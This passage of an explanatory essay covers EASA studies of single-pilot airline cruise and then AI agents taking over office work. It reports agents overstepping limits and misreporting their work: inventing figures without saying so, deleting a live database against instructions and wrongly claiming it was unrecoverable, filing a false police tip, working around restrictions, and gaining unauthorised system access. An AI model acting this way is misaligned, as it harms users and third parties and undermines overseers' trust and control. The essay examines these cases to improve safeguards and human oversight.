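In the A350, each crew flew both scenarios, for a total of 18 runs. The first officer had to decide when to call the captain back, and the captain was then supposed to spend 15 minutes recovering before taking part. In eight runs the first officer chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to recover. Four of those crews changed the choice after the captain returned. One first officer had picked Lisbon without noticing that it had closed.

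Most captains did not wait either. Five of the nine broke the 15-minute rule in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one. Several said that a fixed wait felt artificial and that they would wake faster in a real emergency, but Zon and Roelen warn that people are bad at judging their own sleep inertia. A safety case that relied on captains to wait 15 minutes during a double hydraulic failure would give them a duty that most are unlikely to perform.

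Some results favoured the proposal. In the hydraulic scenario, every first officer switched off the correct pumps, and most captains said the aircraft's displays helped them catch up quickly. Workload was manageable for most, but three first officers rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because an alarm sounded. Pilots also said the A350 made the task far easier than older aircraft would have.

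In the A320 experiment, crews arrived at three in the morning, and the first officer went to sleep about three and a half hours later. Some crews had to deal with an engine fire minutes after the first officer woke. These crews responded as fast as crews that had time to recover, but one of the three first officers who had just woken felt unfit to act, and the captain had to put out the fire alone. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue while the captain was alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

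These samples are much too small to measure risk, as both teams acknowledge. Even if all nine A350 crews had handled the emergency without a mistake, the true failure rate could have been as high as 28 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. With three crews, it could have been as high as 63 percent. The experiments are useful for discovering what can go wrong, such as captains who will not wait, but they provide very little evidence about how often it will.

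#### What the manufacturers did not supply

The manufacturers told Zon and Roelen that new aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and help with handovers, but did not provide details. Companies have commercial reasons to keep unfinished designs private. Zon and Roelen repeatedly write that without these details they could not estimate how effective the handover systems would be. They could list the second pilot's duties but could not check whether the new cockpit would perform them.

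They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA repeated the finding but noted that it took current cockpits as the reference and applied within the limits of the research.

### Unproven and unsafe

The finding does not show that flying with one pilot awake is dangerous. That would take evidence that such flights have more accidents, or that their crews do significantly worse in a fair comparison, and neither experiment could provide it. The researchers would also have failed if they had tried to prove that the practice was less safe than having two pilots on duty.

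A supporter of the proposal could add that the study set a demanding test, since Zon and Roelen required a monitoring system to detect incapacitation about as well as a colleague does. In calm cruise with the autopilot on, taking a few minutes longer to detect it might do no harm. The break-even formula also allows a loss in one duty if another change brings a larger gain, such as automatic emergency descents or pilots who are fresher for landing. The study could not determine whether crews would be less tired overall.

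Pilots already nap in the cockpit. European guidance lets one pilot sleep for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery, so removing a pilot should be compared with a system that sometimes has only one pilot awake. However, EASA says in a safety bulletin that existing periods with one pilot "can result in prolonged unmonitored flight" if that pilot becomes incapacitated, even with modern avionics.

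Those who want to remove an operator should still have to show that the change is safe. Passengers accept the accident rate of airlines that fly with two pilots, so people can ask for evidence that a change to the crew is safe without first showing that it is dangerous. If a manufacturer doesn't provide that evidence, regulators have good reason to withhold approval, but its absence is only weak evidence that the system would fail.

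#### What the regulator has done since

Even before the final report, EASA had put off a decision on reduced crews until the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*. It then shifted its rulemaking from preparing for one pilot in cruise to developing a "smart cockpit" for two pilots that reduces their workload and monitors their alertness. EASA will consider new ways of working only after the technology has proved its benefit in normal two-pilot flights.

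ALPA's *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) treated little of this as final and said that the pressure to reduce crews had not ended. EASA has not ruled out reducing them. Its June 2026 concept paper on artificial intelligence, described in AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, discusses operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

### Keep the operator, specify the duties, or deploy and learn

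People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about what to do.

#### Keep the operator

Unions are the strongest defenders of the view that removing operators makes a system less safe. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign to keep two people in every airliner cockpit (ITF, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*). The unions argue that pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and take over if one falls ill. They have jobs to protect, but the European study supports each of these points.

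Keeping the operators preserves even the duties that nobody has discovered, which analysis cannot guarantee. It also means paying wages and keeping the accidents that operators cause. In the earlier example, the system has six accidents per million hours. If a machine were available that caught 99.8 percent of hazardous events and caused no accidents itself, the rate would fall to two. Keeping the operators for another 10 million hours would then mean 40 extra accidents.

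Keeping an operator also fails as a safeguard if the operator cannot do the job, as when the Cambrian signallers' display showed them false information. An operator kept only to watch a machine may lose the skill to take over from it, while the employer still claims the operator as a safeguard.

#### Specify the duties

Some engineers would list what the operator does, turn the list into requirements and show that the replacement meets them. The result can be better than the operator, such as a detector that stops a wrong-way train within a few metres. This takes months of observation and analysis, and the company often has to pay for both the staff and the automation for a time. Manufacturers must also disclose enough information for someone to check their claims.

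The approach fails when the list omits something that matters, and the example with a 0.6 percent allowance shows how small an omission may be enough. It can also stall when the list is complete. Everyone involved in the European study knew that a second pilot notices illness, but no available device could do this as well. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, reached the same conclusion about the sensors, although Simons had also worked on the study and is not an independent source.

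#### Deploy and learn

Supporters of early deployment point out that no analysis will find everything, and that delay also gets people hurt or killed if humans drive worse than the automated cars. Waymo's record is their best evidence. The company corrected its school-bus fault in about 3,000 cars within two weeks of starting the update, and nobody could correct a fault in 3,000 human drivers that quickly.

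The people harmed are those who happen to be nearby when a missing safety duty is first needed, and they usually haven't agreed to take that risk. Learning from these failures also depends on someone noticing them, and Waymo took about a month to notice its school-bus fault.

The approach suits hazards that occur often, do limited harm and can be fixed quickly. It fails for rare disasters. From 2007 to 2016, commercial jets had about 1.6 accidents per million departures. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new arrangement was no worse, airlines would need about 1.9 million flights without an accident, and passengers would be exposed to the risk for years while those flights accumulated.

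It also needs a regulator willing to reverse a decision. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FAA withdrew an authorisation that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with its conditions. Owners of small jets can hire a second pilot, but an airline industry that had stopped training enough pilots for two-person crews would find it much harder to go back.

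#### Testing the replacement beside the operator

EASA's smart cockpit combines parts of all three. Airlines would use the new systems while both pilots are still on duty, so engineers can compare what the monitor detects with what the other pilot notices. If the survey is roughly right, a fleet flying a million hours a year would have about 2,000 cases of a tired or unwell pilot, which is plenty to test whether a camera recognises drowsiness.

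The same fleet would probably see less than one complete medical incapacitation a year, so engineers would have to rely on simulators, volunteers and analysis for those cases. Regulators would still have to decide how much untested risk to accept before letting the second pilot sleep.

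## AI agents in jobs that people did

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by using software tools, with little or no human action in between. Companies now give agents work that clerks, analysts and programmers used to do, and those workers had hidden duties too. A company usually needs nobody's approval to let an agent pay its suppliers, whereas an airline needs a regulator's approval before it can fly with only one pilot awake.

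### What carries over from trains and aircraft

Offices, like railways, can lose safety duties when a specification leaves them out. Office systems may also rely on a person being slow. A payment system that accepts 500 payments a minute is fairly safe while a clerk needs five minutes for each one, because a repeated mistake can affect only 12 payments in an hour, which gives somebody time to notice it. An agent could make the same mistake 500 times in the first minute.

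Offices document their safety work much less than railways do. Few have a hazard log or a safety case, so engineers find few assigned duties to look up and few analyses whose assumptions they can question. Most of what an experienced office worker does to prevent harm is unwritten. Accounts departments are a partial exception, because auditors expect written controls, such as a rule that whoever adds a supplier to the system may not also pay it.

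Agents can also do far more than a train's automation can. The software on the Yokohama train could cause harm only through the motors, brakes and doors it controlled. An agent with a web browser and an email account can do most of what a person could do at the same desk. Its specification therefore has to cover what the agent must not do as well as what it should do, including things that no sensible worker would do and that nobody thought to forbid.

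In other ways agents are easier to study than train drivers. Software can log every file an agent opens, every command it runs and every message it sends, while a driver's glance along the platform leaves no record. A railway cannot rerun last year's departures, but a company can run an agent on last year's invoices without making any payments and compare its decisions with the clerk's.

### A clerk who pays invoices

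Suppose a clerk at a building firm pays suppliers' invoices. Her job description lists three tasks: match each invoice to an order and a delivery note, enter it in the accounts system, and pay it by the due date. An AI agent could follow the same instructions and would do the job well on most days. The hazard is a payment about to be made to the wrong account or for the wrong amount, and the harm is the money lost.

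A clerk who pays invoices may guard against fraud and mistakes in ways that aren't in her job description. For example, when a timber merchant she has paid for six years sends an invoice with a new bank account, she finds the change odd and rings the number in her own records, because a fraudster would have put a different one on the invoice. When nobody has signed the delivery note for a load of bricks, she asks the site manager whether it arrived. When the system refuses a payment above her £10,000 limit, she leaves it for the finance director.

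| What the clerk does | Loss it prevents | What the agent's specification needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a changed bank account | Payment to somebody posing as the supplier | A comparison with the stored account, a hold on any payment that differs, and a person who confirms the change by a phone number already on file |
| Asks a colleague whether the goods arrived | Payment for goods that never came | The name of the person to ask, a way to reach them, and a rule that no answer means no payment |
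| Stops when the system refuses a payment | A large payment that only one person has looked at | A rule that a refusal ends the attempt, a ban on splitting or rerouting the payment, and a report to the finance director |
| Admits that she cannot read a smudged total | A guess that looks like a real figure | Permission to leave the field blank, and a link from each figure to its place on the invoice |
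| Recognises an old bill under a new invoice number | Paying twice | A comparison of supplier, goods, date and amount as well as number |
| Mentions that a supplier keeps asking for early payment | Money lost when the supplier goes bankrupt | Somebody to tell, and examples of what is worth telling them |

This table may contain all three kinds of hidden duty. The firm's finance policy probably sets the payment limit, which makes stopping at it an assigned duty. If an auditor rated the risk of fraud as low because "staff know our suppliers", noticing the changed account is an assumed duty. Dealing with suppliers who ask for early payment may be the third kind, since nobody has written anything about it.

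Software will do an exact task like comparing account numbers better than a tired clerk. Recognising a supplier in trouble takes judgement, and a list of examples will cover only part of it. The rule about stopping is easy to write but can conflict with how the firm measures success. If the firm scores the agent by the share of invoices it pays on time, an agent that stops at the limit scores worse than one that splits the bill to stay under it. The firm therefore has to count "stopped and reported" as a success.

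A firm can put 299 altered invoices through an agent in an afternoon, whereas an aircraft maker would struggle to put 299 crews through a simulator to show that they respond wrongly less than 1 percent of the time. The invoice test covers only the kinds of alteration the testers thought of, so they should first ask the clerk what kinds she has come across.

### What agents have done when a step failed

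The clerk's habits matter most when the job cannot go ahead as planned. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people and agents in such situations, among many others. They hired 48 freelance workers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups. They recorded both groups' actions and used a language model to turn the recordings into lists of steps.

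People and agents shared 83 percent of their steps, almost always in the same order, but the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower. An engineer who compared only the steps would have missed most of the difference in quality.

In one task, an agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It could not extract them, so it entered plausible invented figures without saying so. In another task, an agent had trouble reading company reports that the user had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead. These reports were public, so the switch may have done no harm, but a user who supplies private accounts needs the agent to use them. The human workers often checked their work partway through and went back to the instructions during long tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage agents to invent data if it rewards them for producing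 a finished file without checking how they produced it.

Companies use agents anyway because they save time and money. On tasks in the study that both agents and people completed successfully, agents took 88.3 percent less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two agent set-ups for which the researchers could estimate a cost came to $0.94 and $2.39. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so the study's success rates are out of date, but later incidents show that agents still sometimes carry on when they should stop and report a problem.

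#### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. By his account, he had repeatedly told it not to make further changes without permission. The agent then ran a command that erased the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and the restoration worked.

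Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from those that hold live data, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Lemkin had put the duty to ask first in writing, so it was not hidden. But the instruction was the only safeguard against a command that the system still let the agent run. Software firms often rely on an assumed duty, trusting programmers to know which database is live and to be careful with it. Separate databases protect the data even if an agent ignores its instructions.

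#### A false police tip

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, reported similar failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report groups them into four categories, which include submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting round a restriction to reach data behind a fee. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), in most of them Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction "instead of stopping". In one, it submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submission.

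On 18 July 2026 a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. The model used the form to submit a false claim that it had seen somebody in the area.

The agent's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A person hired to test web pages would know not to send the police a made-up murder tip, and an employer would not think to mention it. This restraint was an unwritten duty, and banning form submissions would cover only this example of it.

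The harm was small. The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, and Anthropic says all the cases it found in these categories had minimal impact. The company chose them as examples, so they show what can happen but not how often. But the police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, a delay they called unacceptable.

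### Someone has to read the log

An agent's log can record a mistake in full without anyone knowing about it, and another Anthropic investigation shows how much work it takes to find one. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet, and reported three in which it had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

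Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

People could not have done this. At one minute per transcript, reading the flagged 9.2 million would take about 153,000 hours, or 85 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. So a company that relies on its logs needs software to search them, and somebody has to specify what the software looks for. A scan for internet access, for example, would not show that an agent had made up the figures from a bill.

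The firm should decide in advance which of the invoice agent's log entries somebody will check, how soon, and what that person can do about them. Logging everything controls a hazard only if somebody finds the wrong payment while the bank can still recall it.

### Agents that replace workers and agents that assist them

A firm may prefer to keep the clerk and have the agent help her. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, compared the risks of the two arrangements. They had a language model write short scenarios of what could go wrong with an agent in each of 2,078 computer-based job tasks from an American government database. The model labelled the resulting 8,356 scenarios as automation, where the agent does the task alone, or augmentation, where it supports a worker.

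| Type of risk | Scenarios | Share with the agent working alone | Share with the agent assisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads, advises or acts wrongly | 2,558 | 31 percent | 69 percent |
| Workers lose skills or stop checking | 1,782 | 3 percent | 97 percent |
| Operations fail | 744 | 83 percent | 17 percent |
| Company loses money | 485 | 91 percent | 9 percent |

In the scenarios, an agent working alone mostly harms the company, quickly and visibly, while an agent that assists a worker mostly erodes the worker's own abilities over time. The most common form of lost ability, with 1,420 scenarios, is that workers stop questioning the agent's output. At the building firm, the clerk would keep her job, but after a year of accepting the agent's suggestions she might no longer check the account numbers.

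These figures count scenarios that a model wrote, so they don't show how often such failures happen in offices. La Malfa and colleagues asked 45 workers to rate ten scenarios each from their own line of work, and the average plausibility score was 4 out of 5. But a plausible scenario may still be rare, and the collection may leave out common failures. Only 57 scenarios involved fabrication, although Wang and colleagues had seen agents do it in a study of 16 tasks. When La Malfa and colleagues added 233 real incidents and failures, they needed a new category for security and geopolitical risks, which included none of the 8,356 generated scenarios. A model's list of dangers is a useful start, but like a specification that engineers write from a rule book, it can miss things that happen in practice, so somebody still has to watch the work.

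### Human approval as an assumed duty

Many companies deal with the remaining risk by having a person approve the agent's actions. This approval is an assumed duty if the company relies on it without testing whether anyone can do it properly.

Suppose the agent prepares 400 payments a day for all the building firm's branches, and the finance manager has an hour to approve them, or nine seconds each. Checking a changed bank account properly takes two minutes, so she could check only 30 payments. If one payment is fraudulent and she picks the 30 at random, she has a 7.5 percent chance of catching it. The firm's records will still show that she approved all 400.

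Besides time, the manager needs the original invoice and the stored bank details so that she can check the agent's work independently. The screen she approves from probably shows a summary that the agent wrote. If the agent misread the invoice, the summary will contain the same mistake, and she will find nothing wrong with it. The signallers in Wales had this problem when a single fault lost the speed restrictions but left them showing on the screen.

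Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent also wears down the person who does it. Users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. The agent's record is long and technical and arrives faster than anyone can read it, and the reasons the agent gives may not be what determined its actions. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. With less practice, they also lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach agents to take the wrong actions.

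This position paper draws its evidence from other people's research. Its argument about attention is strong because it agrees with decades of findings about people who monitor machines. Its argument that using AI does lasting damage to critical thinking relies on newer studies, some of which the paper describes as initial evidence.

#### Code review at one company

Software companies provide the best measurements of how human checking changes when agents speed up the work. A programmer who wants to change the code submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change goes in. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output with AI.

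Within ten months, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

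These percentages apply to a growing total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. People were not reviewing less, since the number with a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

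The share of changes that the company later had to reverse stayed flat, and so did a rough measure of follow-up fixes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Automated review may have caught the problems that people used to catch, or people may not have been catching many. But He et al. point out that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and did not compare it with a similar company that kept its reviewers.

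*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a broader survey of public code from AI projects at 224 organisations, suggests that whether people review a change depends more on the person in charge than on who or what wrote it. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared once the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

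Programmers disagree about what to do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how reviewers are adapting, reports fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. It also found that developers who used AI to help with reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up. The study quotes the instructions one company, StrongDM, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The policy is bold, but it does not count human review as a safeguard when nobody is reviewing. StrongDM therefore has to show that its tests are good enough by themselves. A company whose reviewers approve everything without comment has to show this too, but may not realise it.

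#### Making approval possible

The building firm could ask its manager to approve fewer payments and check them properly. If eight payments a day go to a new or changed account, checking them takes 16 minutes. The other 392 would then depend on automatic comparisons, so the firm should test the comparisons and stop describing those payments as approved by a person. He and colleagues likewise recommend deciding in advance which changes may be accepted without human review.

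The firm also needs to know how many bad payments the manager catches. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. The firm could occasionally add an altered invoice, with the payment blocked, and record whether she stops it. Such tests also give her something to find, which may help her stay alert. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep up their own skills, all of which takes time that the agent was supposed to save.

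### Whether two checks multiply

A person and an AI that both check the same thing may catch more than either does alone. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this to defend AI systems that score poorly in tests of laboratory safety. If a researcher notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI notices 70 percent, both miss only

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

or 6 percent. The researcher alone would have missed 20 percent. A researcher who is tired and notices only half would miss 50 percent alone and 15 percent with the AI. The reasoning is attractive because software does not get tired at night or become used to a danger it sees every day.

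As with the safeguards in a process plant, the multiplication is correct only if the errors are independent. In general,

share both miss = share the person misses × share of those that the AI also misses

and the AI's 70 percent score does not tell anyone the last number:

| Share of the person's misses that the AI also misses | Share of hazards both miss |
|---|---|
| 30 percent (independent errors) | 6 percent |
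| 60 percent | 12 percent |
| 100 percent | 20 percent, no better than the person alone |

Some hazards are hard for both people and AI agents to spot. A smudged 3 can look like an 8 to either a clerk or an agent, and a skilful forgery is likely to fool both. Radpour multiplied assumed scores to get the figures, and did not measure how often people and AI systems miss the same hazard.

The clerk may also become less careful because she expects the agent to catch problems. Suppose their errors stay independent, but she now catches only a third of the problems. Together they miss 0.67 × 0.3 = 20 percent, the same as she used to miss alone. If she catches fewer, the firm is worse off with the AI than without it. Radpour recognises that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, and calls this the most dangerous case, but expects it to matter little when the AI only advises.

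AI support can reduce human error. Radpour cites a study in which it cut doctors' diagnostic error rate from 22 to 12 percent. The benefit may depend on whether the person or the AI examines the case first. In Radpour's laboratory, a person does the work and the AI then looks for anything he missed. An approver instead sees the agent's answer before forming her own, which Mitchell and colleagues note makes people more likely to agree with it. A clerk who approves invoices could decide whether each one looks right before seeing the agent's opinion.

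### Whether an agent can replace a colleague's check

The firm could have a second agent check the first so that the manager isn't a bottleneck. At $2.39 a task, ten agent runs cost less than one human attempt. But ten copies of a model that cannot read a scanned bill will all fail to read it, and if some of them invent similar figures, their agreement would be misleading. Using a different company's model helps, although models trained on similar material may still make the same mistakes.

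Agents can also fail in how they work together. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent may not pass on information that another needs, or may not ask for information it needs itself. A checking agent might also copy another agent's shortcut. For example, it might stop looking for delivery notes after seeing the first agent get credit for paying an invoice without looking for one.

A rough calculation with assumed numbers shows how much copying could weaken a second check. Suppose an agent takes such a shortcut 2 percent of the time and its checker independently overlooks 2 percent of shortcuts. A shortcut then gets through in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of cases, or 1 in 2,500. If the checker has picked up the habit and overlooks 40 percent of shortcuts, one gets through in 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 of cases, or 1 in 125. The checker would then catch far fewer shortcuts than its score in a separate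 test would suggest.

The 40 percent is an assumption, and it may be too pessimistic. An agent whose only job is to find fault, and which never sees how others got away with something, might do much better. People also pick up bad habits from colleagues, but a human colleague has usually had other jobs and bosses, and may be willing to say that the whole department is doing something wrong. If agents are to take over this duty, the checker should see the original invoice but not the first agent's reasoning, and should run on a different model. The firm should test the two agents together, because their separate scores cannot show whether they fail on the same invoices.

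### What agents can do better

An AI agent can perform some duties that people were supposed to perform but never did. Few clerks compare every new invoice with every bill from the past five years, or call a supplier at five o'clock on a Friday. An agent can make the comparison for each invoice and hold the payment until Monday. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review reached 84 percent of pull requests when human reviewers could not keep up.

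Once somebody has written a duty down, a company can also give it to every copy of the agent. When the clerk learns to ring the number on file, her colleague in another branch may not hear about it for years. Wang and colleagues tried something similar when they gave the agent that had invented figures a description of how people did the task. It then looked at the bills one by one and completed the spreadsheet correctly. The same kind of help made no difference to another agent, which lacked the ability to navigate the files.

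The log can also record each suspicious payment the agent holds, whereas records rarely show the problems that pilots and train drivers catch. The firm can count these held payments, and it can add altered invoices as tests to estimate how many bad invoices the agent misses. After a few months, the firm would know more about the agent's reliability than it ever knew about the clerk's.

These are good reasons to use agents for checking, and they apply to duties that somebody has identified. An agent may still fail to carry out a written duty, as happened with Lemkin's instruction, so the firm should enforce the important ones through permissions, for example by giving the agent no means of paying a new account. A mistake in the instructions also reaches every copy of the agent at once. The agent makes the firm safer overall only if the extra problems it catches and the clerk's errors it avoids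 outweigh the duties lost when it replaces her.

The firm can learn more about those lost duties by running the agent alongside the clerk before she leaves, as a railway can with a safety driver, and recording her reason whenever she changes a payment. She should handle some invoices without seeing the agent's work, so that she doesn't come to rely on it. Three months of this would probably reveal how she deals with unsigned delivery notes and odd bank accounts. It might not reveal what she would do about a supplier close to bankruptcy, unless a supplier got into trouble during the trial or somebody asked her.
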